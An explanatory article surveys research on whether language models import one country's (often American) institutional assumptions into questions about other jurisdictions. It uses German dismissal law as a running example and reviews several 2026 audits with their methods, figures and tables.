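# Do language models carry one country's institutional assumptions into questions about other political systems?

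## What does it mean for a model to assume one country's institutions?

People ask language models about pensions, sick pay, school places, rents, voting and the police, and the correct answer usually depends on where the person lives. A model assumes one country's institutions when it bases its answer on that country's courts, agencies and rules even though the person lives under different ones or never said where they live. The reply can be fluent, and accurate for a resident of that country, but useless to the person who asked.

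### How a model comes to answer

Developers build language models in two broad stages. In the first, they train a neural network (a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) to predict each next word or piece of a word from the ones before it, using an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, a training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After trillions of pieces, the result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the question "Can my employer dismiss me without a reason?", a base model may answer it, but it may equally add a second question, as on a page of frequently asked questions, or somebody's complaint about a manager, as on a forum.

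The second stage, instruction tuning, turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers collect requests and good replies, which people often write or rank, and adjust the network further to make similar replies more probable. The resulting assistant answers the question and mostly stays on topic.

Neither stage of training requires the model to determine which country a question is about, unless the developers include examples that teach it to ask. The model learned about dismissal from texts by American law firms, British advice charities, German ministries and many other sources, and a lawyer in Ohio writing for local readers has little reason to keep mentioning the United States. When a question doesn't name a country, the model gives whatever reply its training made probable. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) lists four possible responses: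 the model may ask which country the user means, compare several, explain the matter in general terms, or answer based on one country. The company that runs the assistant can also supply the country, for instance through hidden instructions or localization, which outside researchers cannot see.

### One question in two countries

A question's jurisdiction is the country, or part of a country, whose rules apply to it. The dismissal question, for example, has nearly opposite answers in Ohio and Germany.

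According to *Termination guidance for employers* (2025), a page on the US government's information site, every state except Montana allows "at-will" employment, in which either side can end the job at any time and for any reason that is not illegal. Illegal reasons include discrimination based on race, sex, disability or age (for workers 40 and over), among other grounds. They also include retaliation against someone who reported unsafe or unlawful practices, and a worker's refusal to commit an illegal act. Workers with a signed contract, a union agreement or a public-sector job may be exempt. So a private-sector employer in Ohio can fire a worker who has neither a contract nor a union at any time, unless the reason is illegal.

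A firm of forty people in Leipzig cannot dismiss an employee it hired in 2019 without a reason the law accepts. The relevant law is the Dismissal Protection Act, which Germany's federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, publishes as *Kündigungsschutzgesetz (KSchG)*. Once a job has lasted more than six months, a dismissal has no legal effect unless the employer can base it on something about the person, the person's conduct, or urgent operational needs that rule out keeping the person on. The employer has to prove the facts. If the reason is operational, the employer must also weigh length of service, age, dependants and severe disability when choosing whom to dismiss.

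Her next steps are just as specific. She has three weeks from receiving the written notice to file a claim at the labour court for a declaration that the dismissal has not ended her employment. If she misses the deadline, the dismissal counts as valid from the start, however weak the employer's ground was. The court can admit a late claim only in narrow cases, such as when she could not have filed in time despite all reasonable care. She may also object to the works council (the staff's elected representatives) within a week of the dismissal, but she still needs to file the court claim and, under the Act, should attach the council's comments to it.

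Severance pay is secondary in this scheme. An employer who dismisses for operational reasons can offer, in the notice, half a month's pay for each year of service to an employee who lets the three weeks pass without suing. Otherwise, the Act provides for severance mainly where a court has found that the dismissal did not end the job and one side then persuades it that the two cannot reasonably keep working together. This severance is usually capped at twelve months' pay, rising to eighteen for older employees with long service.

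For some German employees, the answer is much closer to yes. The requirement of a reason does not protect anyone in their first six months, or people hired since 2004 at firms with ten or fewer employees (part-timers count as a half or three quarters). The three-week deadline still applies in small firms. An adviser who knows the country therefore still needs other facts, and the country determines which ones matter. An American adviser would start with the motive behind the dismissal, while a German adviser would start with when the letter arrived.

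The answer also depends on when the question is asked. Knauth (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung* that by November 2026 the German labour minister, Alexander Schweitzer, had drafted a law that would loosen dismissal protection for high earners. Schebitz (2026), in *Kündigungsschutz für Gutverdiener*, stresses that this is only a ministry draft and none of it is in force.

### Four ways to get it wrong

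Suppose the employee in Leipzig puts her question to an assistant in English. A reply can fail her in four quite different ways.

**The wrong country.** The assistant replies that employment is at will and that her employer needs no reason to dismiss her, provided the motive is not discriminatory. That is sound advice in Ohio. If she had not mentioned Germany, the reply shows the model's default country, the one whose institutions it assumes when a question names none. If she had mentioned Germany, the model has made an imported assumption, meaning it has applied something true of one country's institutions to another's. Wang and Suresh describe a very similar case, in which a model bases its answer to a user living in Germany on American unemployment insurance without saying so. They also cite a business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI-generated advice that applied US tax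 rules to Canadian taxpayers, which shows that the error happens in real use, though not how often.

Defaulting to American institutions is not in itself an error, since the same reply would have served a user in Ohio. If the reply opens with "In the United States", a reader in Leipzig can at least see the mismatch. A bare "yes" also does not prove that the model assumed American law, because for somebody four months into a job in Leipzig it could be a rough summary of German law. One has to look at the reasons and institutions in the reply to tell which country's law it is based on.

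**The assistant can identify the right country and still get a fact wrong.** It might name Germany and the correct statute but give her six weeks to go to court. The Act's six-week period applies to ships' crews who receive notice at sea. Or it might tell someone hired in 2019 by a firm of eight that the Act protects her because the firm has more than five employees. That threshold now applies only to people whose jobs began before 2004. Both mistakes are serious, but neither involves another country's rules.

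A model can also state true facts but organize them around another country's concepts, which is harder to see. The assistant tells her that German employees enjoy strong protection, that she may have a claim for "wrongful termination", that she should gather evidence of an unlawful motive, and that German courts can award up to twelve months' pay. A lawyer who checked the statements about Germany one at a time might find no errors. But the advice follows the American scheme, in which the worker has to find a forbidden reason for the dismissal. In the German scheme, the employer has to show a permitted reason, and the worker normally claims the job itself. An employee who follows this advice may spend a month collecting emails and negotiating over severance. By then her dismissal counts as valid, and she has lost the protection.

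The assistant may get the law right but express **another country's political values**, adding that rules like these are bad for the economy or that at-will employment is barbaric. People may object to a model volunteering such views, but the views do not change the deadline. It is also hard to say whose views they are, since Schebitz reports that the German ministry itself justifies its draft partly by firms' reluctance to hire.

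### Institutions and opinions

Research on models' political values is older and has its own tests. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys, and found that one model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Opinion questions like these have no correct answer, but a researcher can look up the correct answer to the dismissal question once they know the country and a few facts about the job.

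A model's opinions and its institutional assumptions can match different countries. One model might express the average American's opinions and still tell the employee in Leipzig to go to the labour court in time, while another might praise German labour law but give her advice that loses her the job. There is some evidence that opinions and institutional assumptions do differ in this way. When Durmus and colleagues asked their survey questions in Russian or Chinese, the model's opinions did not move closer to those of Russians or Chinese. In the audit by Wang and Suresh, models gave answers based on Chinese institutions much more often when the same questions were asked in Chinese rather than English. The studies used different models three years apart, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to infer a model's institutional assumptions from its scores on an opinion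 survey.

From here on, "institutional assumption" means either a wrong-country answer or a foreign concept. Political judgement and plain factual error are separate, but studying institutional assumption or political judgement also requires measuring factual error. Suppose a model gets forty out of a hundred questions about German institutions wrong. If the mistakes follow no pattern (wrong deadlines, outdated thresholds, invented agencies), the model knows too little about Germany. If thirty of them match the American rule, the model appears to be substituting American rules, and teaching it more German facts may not fully fix the problem. The two causes can also combine, since a model that knows little German law may fill the gaps with the law it knows best. A test therefore has to record each wrong answer and compare it with other countries' rules, because the percentage of correct answers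 doesn't show which kind of mistake the model made.

### Terms for finding the foreign part

An underspecified question does not name a jurisdiction, even though its answer depends on one. Wang and Suresh wrote sixty such prompts, including "Employment contract rules and termination protections", and removed every country name, statute, agency and local term that might have indicated a place. These prompts show which country a model assumes by default. Testing whether it can answer correctly about Germany, however, requires a question that names Germany.

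To tell whether an answer uses foreign concepts, we need a description of how countries' institutions differ. One useful idea from comparative politics is the typology, which sorts countries into types by a few stated features. If the feature is how a country pays for health care, Britain is among the countries that rely mainly on general taxation, and Germany is among those that rely mainly on compulsory insurance contributions. Once the features are written down, the complaint that an answer about Germany "sounds American" can be restated as a claim that a second person can check, that the answer describes Germany as if it belonged to a different type.

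A functional equivalent is a different institution that does the same job in another country. For example, a union agreement in Ohio can stop an employer from dismissing union members without a reason, roughly as the Dismissal Protection Act does for the employee in Leipzig. Equivalents are a legitimate way to explain an unfamiliar system. An assistant can help an American who has moved to Leipzig by calling the German court claim a rough counterpart of an American wrongful-termination suit, then adding that the employee must file it within three weeks and that it aims at keeping the job. The assistant makes an error if it draws the comparison but leaves out those details.

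### Why "US-centric" is a hypothesis

The imported assumptions need not be American, though "US-centrism" may turn out to be a fair description for questions in English. An assistant could instead tell the employee in Leipzig that she has suffered "unfair dismissal" and should apply to an employment tribunal, which is British. It could also send her to a *conseil de prud'hommes*, the French labour court, or to the arbitration commission that hears labour disputes in China.

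These cases also show how a careless test could confirm the hypothesis simply because of its design. Britain, France and China all restrict dismissal without a reason, at least for many employees. An assistant that assumed any of these countries' rules would probably answer "no", which is correct for her, and get only the court, the deadline and the remedy wrong. A test that scored only the yes or no would therefore detect American assumptions but miss British, French or Chinese ones. The finding by Wang and Suresh about questions in Chinese, which held for both American and Chinese models, is already evidence against the United States as a universal default.

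The same error occurs within countries, when a model treats one region's rules as the whole country's. "American employers can dismiss at will" is wrong in Montana. An answer about "UK employment law" may describe only the law of Great Britain, although Northern Ireland has its own. Audits that label answers by country will tend to miss this error, because an assistant that gave a user in Montana the rule from Ohio would still have picked the right country.

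## Which country do models assume when the question names none?

In three audits published in 2026, researchers asked language models questions that named no country and recorded which country's institutions appeared in the answers. The headline figures for American answers range from about 9% to about 75%. The audits tested different models, but much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted as American.

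### Sixty prompts in English and Chinese

A person read every answer in Wang and Suresh's audit. The sixty prompts are short noun phrases such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "The public pension system for retirees". A bilingual researcher wrote each one in English and Chinese, and Wang and Suresh gave both versions to seven models, four from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

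Each model received every prompt under three conditions. The first had no system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The second had a system prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant and asked for a direct, concise answer. The third had a system prompt that required a single best answer. Sixty prompts, two languages, seven models and three conditions gave 2,520 answers.

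An annotator fluent in both languages gave each answer one of six labels without seeing which model had written it. "US", "China" and "Other" are for answers based on one country's institutions, whether the answer names the country or only implies it by mentioning, say, the IRS (the American tax agency) or China's State Council. "Multiple" is for answers that name two or more countries without settling on one. "Generic" is for answers that give only general principles, and "None" is for refusals and off-topic replies. A second person relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed on 125. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78. That is respectable for six labels, but only one person labelled the other 2,370 answers.

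The table gives the percentage of answers under each label for two of the three conditions. The "helpful assistant" prompt changed the US and China shares little for the American models, but when the Chinese models were tested in Chinese, their China share fell from 61.7% to 46.1%.

| Condition | Developers | Language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
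| No added prompt | American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| No added prompt | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| No added prompt | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Single answer | American | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Single answer | American | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| Single answer | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
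| Single answer | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

The language of the prompt mattered far more than the nationality of the developer. With no added prompt, American-made models based 29.2% of their English answers on US institutions and 42.9% of their Chinese answers on Chinese institutions. They almost never gave a US answer to a Chinese prompt. The effect of language had the same direction in all seven models under all three conditions, but its size is much less certain because seven models are a small sample. For the American models, the share of answers based on Chinese institutions was 42.5 percentage points higher in Chinese than in English, with a 95% interval from 17 to 65 points.

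In English, most answers did not commit to a country until the system prompt pushed the model to choose one. Across all seven models, about 24% of English answers assumed the US with no added prompt, compared with 74.5% when the model had to give a single answer. The share of Chinese answers that assumed China rose only from 51% to 53.3%. The American default in English therefore appears mostly when the model is made to choose, and an ordinary request for concision was not enough to trigger it.

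Even when models were told to give one answer, between 40% and 47% of the Chinese answers stayed generic, and 21.2% of the English answers from American models used a country or region other than the United States or China. That category groups Britain, India and the European Union together. A few prompts invite such answers, including one about value-added tax, which the United States does not have.

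Assuming China's institutions when a prompt is in Chinese is a more reasonable guess about the user than assuming those of the United States when a prompt is in English. The prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Some of the wording also suggests China. The Chinese version of "Administrative appeal and reconsideration procedures" contains *xingzheng fuyi*, the term in the title of China's Administrative Reconsideration Law. Wang and Suresh allow that translated wording may contribute to the result and do not claim to have isolated the effect of language. The guess still fails the people they worry about, such as a Chinese speaker who has moved to Leipzig and wants to know about a dismissal in Germany.

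Two features of the design limit how well the percentages describe real use. People in trouble with an employer rarely type "Employment contract rules and termination protections". That phrase reads like an encyclopedia title and probably invites general or comparative answers, while a worker's actual question might draw a more definite reply. The six labels also don't include one for answers that only ask which country the user means, even though Wang and Suresh recommend asking. Such answers would presumably be labelled "Generic" or "None".

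### Counting American answers in other languages

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) uses full questions with short factual answers. Its test set, LocQA, has 44 of them, including "How many seats are there in the parliament?", "How many paid vacation days are workers legally entitled to?" and "What kind of electric plug is used in households?" Bilingual annotators translated the questions into twelve languages and tried to keep each translation neutral. The Hebrew version, for instance, uses the general word for a parliament rather than "Knesset", which would point to Israel. They then looked up the correct answers for 49 locales, each a country paired with a language, so Canada counts once for English and once for French.

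The researchers asked 32 models the bare questions, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. A language model acting as judge recorded which of the known answers each reply presented as correct. People agreed with 92% of a sample of 80 judgments. When the researchers used a judge from a different company, the models' US-bias scores correlated at 0.99 with the original scores.

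Counting American answers directly would mislead, because some of them are also correct elsewhere. The legal drinking age, for example, is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States. The US-bias score therefore subtracts the overlap that coincidence would produce:

$$B_{US} = P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{expected}}$$

The observed part is the share of replies that contain the American answer. The expected part is the fraction of that language's countries for which the American answer is correct, averaged over all questions.

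Suppose a model receives four of the questions in Portuguese, for which LocQA covers Brazil and Portugal. They ask about the shape of a stop sign, the national emergency number, the currency and the date of the constitution. Stop signs are octagonal in all three countries, so the American answer is right for both Brazil and Portugal and that question contributes 1. The American answers to the other three are wrong in both places and contribute 0. The expected share is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. (Had Brazil shared an American answer and Portugal not, that question would have contributed a half.)

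Suppose the model replies that stop signs are octagonal; that the currency is the real in Brazil and the euro in Portugal; that Brazil's constitution dates from 1988; and that the emergency number is 190 in Brazil, 112 in Portugal and 911 in the United States. The American answer appears in two of the four replies, so the observed share is 0.50 and the score is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

The real average was very close to that. Across all 32 models and the eleven languages other than English, Mor-Lan and colleagues expected the American answer in 26% of replies and found it in 50%, a score of 0.24. Individual models' scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4, which means Grok 4 included the American answer in roughly two out of three replies.

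The imaginary model in the example told its user nothing false, and it labelled 911 as American. It still earned a score slightly above the average. The score does not distinguish a reply that lists the United States among other countries from one that mistakes the user's country for the United States. The researchers therefore also sorted the American answers by what the reply did with them:

- Intrusion, at 17.5% of replies, adds the American answer to the correct local one. Asked in Korean for the international phone code, a model said it depended on the location and listed South Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan.
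- Selection, at 8.7%, picks the option that matches the American one where a language's countries differ. A model that answered "911" in Spanish was right for Mexico but wrong for Spain.
- Erasure, at 6.5%, replaces the local answer altogether. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gave the date of the American one.
- Framing, at 1.4%, explains the local answer by contrast with the United States.

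Erasure is the serious failure for someone who needs to act on the answer, and selection is serious for users in the countries left out. Together they account for about 15% of replies, compared with the headline figure of 50%.

The baseline assumes, in effect, that a reply gives one country's answer chosen at random, but a reply may list several. A model that lists the emergency numbers of Spain and Mexico includes "911" without referring to the United States, and the baseline allows only for the fraction of Spanish-speaking countries that use that number. A model that lists many countries will therefore tend to score higher on US bias even if it treats them all evenly. Instruction tuning raises both the number of answers per reply and the US-bias score.

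The judge found no usable answer in 18.2% of replies, with rates from 5% to 51% across models. These replies push the score the other way, toward zero, so a score near zero can mean either that a model adapts well to each language or that it seldom gives a concrete answer. Excluding them did not greatly change the ranking of the models (the two rankings correlate at 0.81), so they probably affect a few individual scores more than the overall finding.

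The average scores also differ widely between subjects. Questions about the state and country scored highest, at 0.30. The American answer would have been right by coincidence in only 10% of those cases, but it appeared in 41%. This group is the closest LocQA comes to a score for institutions. It includes parliaments, elections, parental leave and compulsory schooling, but also plugs and the national anthem. Questions about leisure and culture scored 0.07. Law scored lowest, at 0.05, but that group has only three questions, on jaywalking, paid leave and pepper spray. Two of them have yes-or-no answers, and across the group the American answer was right by coincidence more than half the time, so a model could assume American law on such questions with little effect on the score.

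### Large countries crowd out small ones

LocQA also shows which countries models favour among those that share a language. Mor-Lan and colleagues divided each country's share of the models' answers by its share of the answers in the data, so a ratio above 1 means the models favour that country's answers. In English, the ratio was above 1 for the United States and below 1 for Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. In French, the models over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In Spanish, they over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador.

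Population, measured on a logarithmic scale, explains 41% of the variation between locales. Each tenfold increase in the number of speakers goes with a ratio about 0.19 higher. A worker in Honduras who asks in Spanish about parental leave may well get an answer that relies on assumptions from Mexico or Spain.

Models can also favor some regions within one country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about everyday customs in India without naming a region. With five regions to choose from, random guessing would pick each one 20% of the time. The models picked Central India between 24.7% and 28.8% of the time and North India between 22.4% and 26.1%. The questions covered customs, not institutions, but many public services in India also vary by state.

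### Questions people really asked

Unlike those two test sets, *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from real users. They come from four sets of English-language conversations with chatbots, recorded between 2023 and 2025. The researchers kept 3,077 requests for information on sensitive subjects, mainly money, health, personal values, security, law and politics. They then put the requests to newer models and had a model judge check the answers for several faults, including defaulting to the United States.

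Under their written rule for that fault, the judge first checks the question for an explicit sign of a country, such as a place name, a national currency or a scheme like Britain's NHS. If there is none, the judge checks the answer for American institutions or rules that the model presents as if they applied everywhere. The listed signs include American regulators named as the main authority, dollar amounts given as universal norms, and at-will employment, the doctrine that would mislead the employee in Leipzig. The judge fails the answer if it contains such signs and neither says clearly that they are American nor suggests checking local rules.

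Without web search, the models failed on 9.13% of the requests. The rate was 9.91% for factual questions and 8.66% for requests for analysis or advice. Giving the models web search did not lower the overall rate. GPT-5.4 did best on factual questions, failing on 4.9%, compared with 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The three companies rank in the same order in Wang and Suresh's English results, where GPT-5.4 gave US answers 25% of the time across all three conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 43% and Gemini 3 Flash 54%. Because the two audits used different methods, the matching order suggests a real difference between products, although the audits tested different Anthropic and Google models and three companies are too few to prove much.

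The 9% rate is much lower than LocQA's 50%, but it is a share of all the sensitive requests, including many to which no country is relevant, such as "Foods high in protein" and "How do I establish boundaries?" If the country mattered for a third of the requests, and all the failures were among those, their failure rate would be about 27%. The third is an illustrative assumption. Someone would have to label which requests depend on a jurisdiction to measure the actual share.

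American defaults are also hard to recognize. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand, their kappa for this fault was 0.28. It rose only to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements, while agreement on four of the other faults ended at about 0.80 or higher. Their published examples suggest why. One model was asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers and answered with the IRS, the Department of Agriculture and the US government's jobs site, which is a clear case. Another was asked for the easiest way to make the most money and suggested Craigslist, DoorDash and TaskRabbit. The researchers count this as US bias too, but the answer mentions no law or agency, and a reader could reasonably disagree. The model judge was right on 83% of the American-default cases in its own test, but the test included only 31 such cases.

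Finally, the rule counts defaults, whether or not they are errors, and nobody knows how many of the people who wrote these requests were American. The conversation collections are also a poor sample of the world's users. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from one of the four, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found that 76.3% of the prompts were in English, the language of about 26% of internet users. Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian had one conversation each. Ceron and colleagues kept only the requests in English, so their 9% doesn't cover people who ask in other languages.

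### Do the audits contradict each other?

Two of the results appear to conflict, mostly because the audits count replies differently. Mor-Lan and colleagues find American answers in half of all replies to questions in other languages, while Wang and Suresh find that prompts in Chinese lead models to China and hardly ever to the United States. The table shows how each audit would record four possible replies to a question in Chinese about how many days of paid vacation the law guarantees. Ceron and colleagues wrote their rule for English requests, but it works equally well here.

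| Reply | Wang and Suresh | Mor-Lan and colleagues | Ceron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days after a year's work, under State Council rules | China | No American answer | No US default |
| Five days in China, seven in Singapore, none in the United States | Multiple | American answer | No US default |
| None, because federal law does not require any | US | American answer | US default |
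| None in the United States, but check the rules where you live | US | American answer | No US default |

The three-country comparison explains most of the apparent contradiction. It counts toward the American total in LocQA but not in Wang and Suresh's audit, because they looked for the main framework of the answer. The rates are also roughly consistent. With no added prompt, between 7.5% and 18.9% of Wang and Suresh's Chinese answers compared several countries, depending on where the developer was based, and intrusion in LocQA averaged 17.5%.

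A gap remains even when only erasure is counted. Erasure made up 6.5% of the replies in LocQA, whereas only about 1% of the Chinese answers in the other audit rested on American institutions. LocQA's figure is an average over eleven languages, and Chinese may have less erasure than most. The gap may also arise because LocQA covers more models, or because models more easily give the wrong country's answer to a question that calls for a single number than to one about a broad topic like "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". Applying both rules to one set of answers would show which explanation is right.

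The rule used by Ceron and colleagues flags only American defaults. As the first row of the table shows, a reply can assume China without saying so and still pass. A reply that assumed Britain would pass too. For a user in Singapore, either reply is as wrong as one that assumes the United States. In an English-only audit, this gap matters mainly for British, Indian or Australian defaults, which the 9% excludes.

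A reply that lists the United States among other countries could be biased or helpful. Mor-Lan and colleagues call such additions gratuitous. Wang and Suresh recommend a very similar reply, a short overview of several jurisdictions, when the system has to answer before the user's country is known. Both positions are reasonable. The Korean speaker who received three phone codes got the right one, clearly labelled, and could ignore the rest. But if the United States is listed whatever the language, while neighbouring countries appear only occasionally, the model is treating it as the world's standard of comparison, and users elsewhere have to read past American rules to reach their own.

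One way to tell whether the lists favor the United States is to compare it with other foreign countries. If replies in Korean mention it no more often than Japan or China, the lists don't favor it. If they mention it several times as often, they are skewed toward it, though this is much less harmful than erasure. LocQA's intrusion measure can't distinguish these cases because it records only whether the American answer is present. The next study counted every country.

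### When the model has to pick a place

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 open questions about culture in a broad sense, from food and dance to law and government. They put the questions in 24 languages to eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2. Each question had a blank in place of the country, followed by an instruction to be brief and pick the place. A model judge extracted the places mentioned in each reply, and it was right on 98% of the 264 replies the researchers checked.

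The language of the question usually determined which country the models assumed. On average, 66% of references were to countries where that language is official, with models ranging from 43% to 78%. This agrees with the audit by Wang and Suresh and extends it well beyond Chinese. The share was highest for languages with little text on the web, reaching 83% in Assamese, compared with 48% in Chinese and 31% in English.

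Surprisingly, Japan was the most mentioned country outside the home countries for five of the eight models, and it tied with the United States for a sixth. In English, Japan had 2,893 mentions in 10,560 replies and the United States had 2,028. Questions in Chinese produced 4,781 mentions of China, 2,064 of Japan and 1,460 of the United States. In Korean, the United States came first among foreign countries with 1,308 mentions, followed by Japan with 1,064 and China with 663. Models therefore mention the United States more often than most other foreign countries, but they mention at least one, Japan, about as often.

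Wang and Suresh required one answer to questions about public institutions in English, and three quarters of the answers were American. Japan came first when Fernandez de Landa and colleagues required one place for cultural questions in English, but it dropped to third or fourth on politics and history. Their result does not mean that a model asked in English about unemployment benefits will answer from Japan. The instruction to choose a place invites the model to pick a good illustration, which is a different task from guessing where the user lives, and Japan is an obvious choice for questions about etiquette or traditional crafts. Together, the studies show that a model has no single default country. The default depends on the subject as well as the language, which is a good reason to test health insurance, local councils and heads of state separately.

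### Newer models

Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in these audits. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), which tests models' knowledge rather than which country they assume by default. It contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from school exams, professional licences and similar sources in 86 countries, each with an English translation. One group of questions is "region-conditional", meaning that the right answer depends on the country. These questions cover speed limits, voting ages and civil procedure, as well as some matters that countries dispute, such as interpretations of history.

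Translation into English removes a clue to where the question came from. If models use that clue, their accuracy should fall more on region-conditional questions than on mathematics or physics, whose answers are the same everywhere. That is what happened with the three strongest models for which the comparison is cleanest:

| Model | Fall on region-conditional questions | Fall on questions with the same answer everywhere |
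|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.0 points | 5.6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6 points | 2.7 points |

The extra loss is about 7 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 2 for each of the others. This is consistent with newer models still inferring the country from the language of the question and making more errors when that language is English. It does not show that the wrong answers fit the United States, because Romanou and colleagues report only whether each answer was correct, not which country a wrong answer would have fit.

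Multiple choice may also make the problem look smaller than it is. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on social norms in different countries and found that, without context, they treated the norms of English-speaking countries as the default. The gap was between 22 and 26 points when the models wrote their own answers, but only between −1 and 11 points when they chose from a list. A model can often pick the local answer from four options but fail to produce it unprompted. People who ask an assistant about their pension do not supply a list of options, so an audit of current models would need to use open-ended questions, as LocQA did, and record which country each answer applies to.

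## Do models get the institutions right once the country is named?

Suppose the employee in Leipzig asks again and adds "I'm in Germany". If the assistant now tells her to go to the labour court within three weeks, it had learned the German rule but failed to apply it the first time. If it still gets the rule wrong, it may never have learned it, and naming the country can't fix that. For large, well-documented jurisdictions, the strongest models of 2026 mostly choose the right rule once the question names the place. For poor countries, and for the laws of individual states, the evidence is thinner and points more towards the models not having learned the rules.

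### Two kinds of failure

A model can have local knowledge but fail to select it until the country is named. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it gave the correct answer, "green".

They then tested seven models on questions such as which of two names or cities is more likely, using Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. They asked each question in English after a sentence like "I live in Turkey", and again in the local language with no country named. Most models' accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher when the prompt named the country. The gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B. The models therefore had much of the local knowledge but often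 didn't use it when the prompt didn't name the country.

A single local word, such as the name of a dish, currency or city, removed most of the gap. An employee who mentions Leipzig may get an answer that fits Germany without naming the country. But the study used older models and tested names and cities rather than institutions, so it is better evidence of how the failure works than of how common it is today.

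*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) reports the opposite failure. Alrajeh asked three free models which article of a law governs a given matter, such as sending personal data abroad. Half the questions were about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and half about Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Every question named the law, so the models did not have to guess the jurisdiction. On direct questions, they cited the correct GDPR article at least 94% of the time but the correct Saudi article only 7% to 40% of the time. Results were about the same in Arabic and English.

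The wrong Saudi citations do not appear to come from European law. About 40% of them fell within three articles of the correct one, which suggests that the models had partly learned the right law. Alrajeh also included false-premise questions, which assume something the named country does not have, to see whether the model corrects the assumption. Some of these asked which Saudi article grants a right that exists in the GDPR but not in the Saudi law, such as the right to move one's data to another company. None of the 15 answers to these questions gave the GDPR's article number.

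The models were much worse at rejecting false premises. The prompt always let them reply that no such article exists, but across all the unanswerable questions, they declined to name an article 89% of the time for the GDPR and only 50% of the time for the Saudi law. A model that doesn't import a foreign rule on its own may still accept one that the user's question assumes.

The sample is small because limits on free use left Alrajeh with 372 of the 720 planned answers, and only 55 of those came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' own confidence was not a useful warning sign, since it averaged 0.91 out of 1 for the fabricated citations.

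### The errors that remain

A model can also keep giving another country's answer after the user names the right country. Mor-Lan and colleagues tested for this by putting the place before each LocQA question, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" They used a model to judge whether each reply gave the correct local answer and whether it contained the American one. They then compared each model's accuracy with the share of its errors that contained the American answer.

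More accurate models tended to have a larger American share. The correlation was 0.49 across all the models and 0.64 among those with accuracy above 70%. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise in perfect step, and 0 that they are unrelated.)

This does not mean that better models give more American answers. Suppose two models answer 100 questions each:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
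|---|---|---|
| Errors | 30 | 10 |
| Errors that give the American answer | 6 | 4 |
| American share of errors | 20% | 40% |

The stronger model gives fewer wrong American answers than the weaker one, but they make up twice as large a share of its errors because other errors dropped much more sharply, from 24 to 6.

Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge doesn't fully explain why models give the American answer, because if it did, the tendency should fade as models learn more. That is plausible, but the mix of questions could produce the same pattern. Some LocQA questions, such as whether drivers may turn right on a red light, have only two possible answers, so if the local and American answers differ, every wrong answer is the American one. Strong models may have mastered the questions about names and dates but still get some of these wrong, which would raise the American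 share of their errors without any bias towards the United States.

The same caution about shares applies to *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), which tested models on questions about pictures from Korea. After the researchers made vague questions explicit, gaps in cultural knowledge accounted for 19.0% of the remaining errors, up from 12.7%. The share rose because clearer questions changed the mix of errors, not because the models had less knowledge of Korea. Rewording could not fill some of the gaps. For example, models mistook orange bags of sand, kept beside a rural road for winter snow, for wasp traps.

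### The same legal problems in three cities

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared models' knowledge of the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Because legal systems are hard to compare statute by statute, they used functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts from a practical problem and compares how each system solves it.

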